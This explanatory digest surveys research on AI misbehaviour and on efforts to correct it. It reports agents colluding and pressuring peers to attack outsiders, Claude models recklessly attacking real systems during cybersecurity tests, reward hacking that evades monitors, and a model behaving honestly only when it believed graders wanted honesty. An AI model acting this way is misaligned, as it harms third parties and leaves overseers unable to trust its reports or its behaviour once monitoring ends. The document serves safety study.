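The agents also cooperated in ways that simple selfishness doesn't explain. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others recruited them for this and pressured them heavily, often choosing agents that had little chance of passing anyway. This cooperation made the group's attack on outsiders more effective, so a model that scores well on helping its partners is not necessarily safer for everyone else.

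In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done.

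Recklessness is also part of human psychopathy, where it usually comes with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term plans. These models, however, worked on a single task for roughly 10 to 34 hours. They were more like an employee who ignores safety rules to meet a deadline.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives. Anthropic at first accepted that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later tested this explanation by editing the record of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and letting the model continue. Making it clearer that the systems were real changed the model's behavior little, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore explained less than it had seemed to. METR's conclusions also rest heavily on agents' written reasoning, and METR had to rely on AI systems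 to read most of it because there was so much.

On the available evidence, both sets of incidents look more like instrumental behavior than dominance motivation. A third possibility is that training made the models so persistent that they kept going out of something like habit. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models misbehaved about equally whether or not it would achieve anything, which fits this explanation better than careful calculation. An agent that seeks access as a means should stop seeking it when it is useless, but a persistent one might keep trying.

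### Training toward honesty and cooperation

Bad behavior can spread from a narrow set of examples, and OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that good behavior can spread too. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the model improved on a range of other safety tests.

OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 51,000 attempts. The model improved in subject areas that the training hadn't covered and on separate safety tests. It also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character.

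The same training had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that newer models had less room to improve, and that the training data may not have been good enough to teach them anything more.

Anthropic's investigation supports the same conclusion. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's models had also interpreted evidence in self-serving ways less often since the Claude 4 series, and adding more training environments aimed at good behavior reduced this further. So this fault did not grow as the models became more capable. However, 30% is still high, and the later models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

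Developers can also try to stop reinforcement learning from teaching models bad habits. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined what a model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This prevented even some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The researchers have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

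Reward-seeking makes all such improvements harder to interpret. A model that has learned to value honesty and a model that has learned that graders reward honesty will both do well on honesty tests. The late version of o3, for example, usually kept its promise only when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own method could help. If a model given training like OpenAI's kept its promises even when it believed the grader rewarded breaking them, that would be much better evidence of an honest disposition than a high score on an ordinary test.
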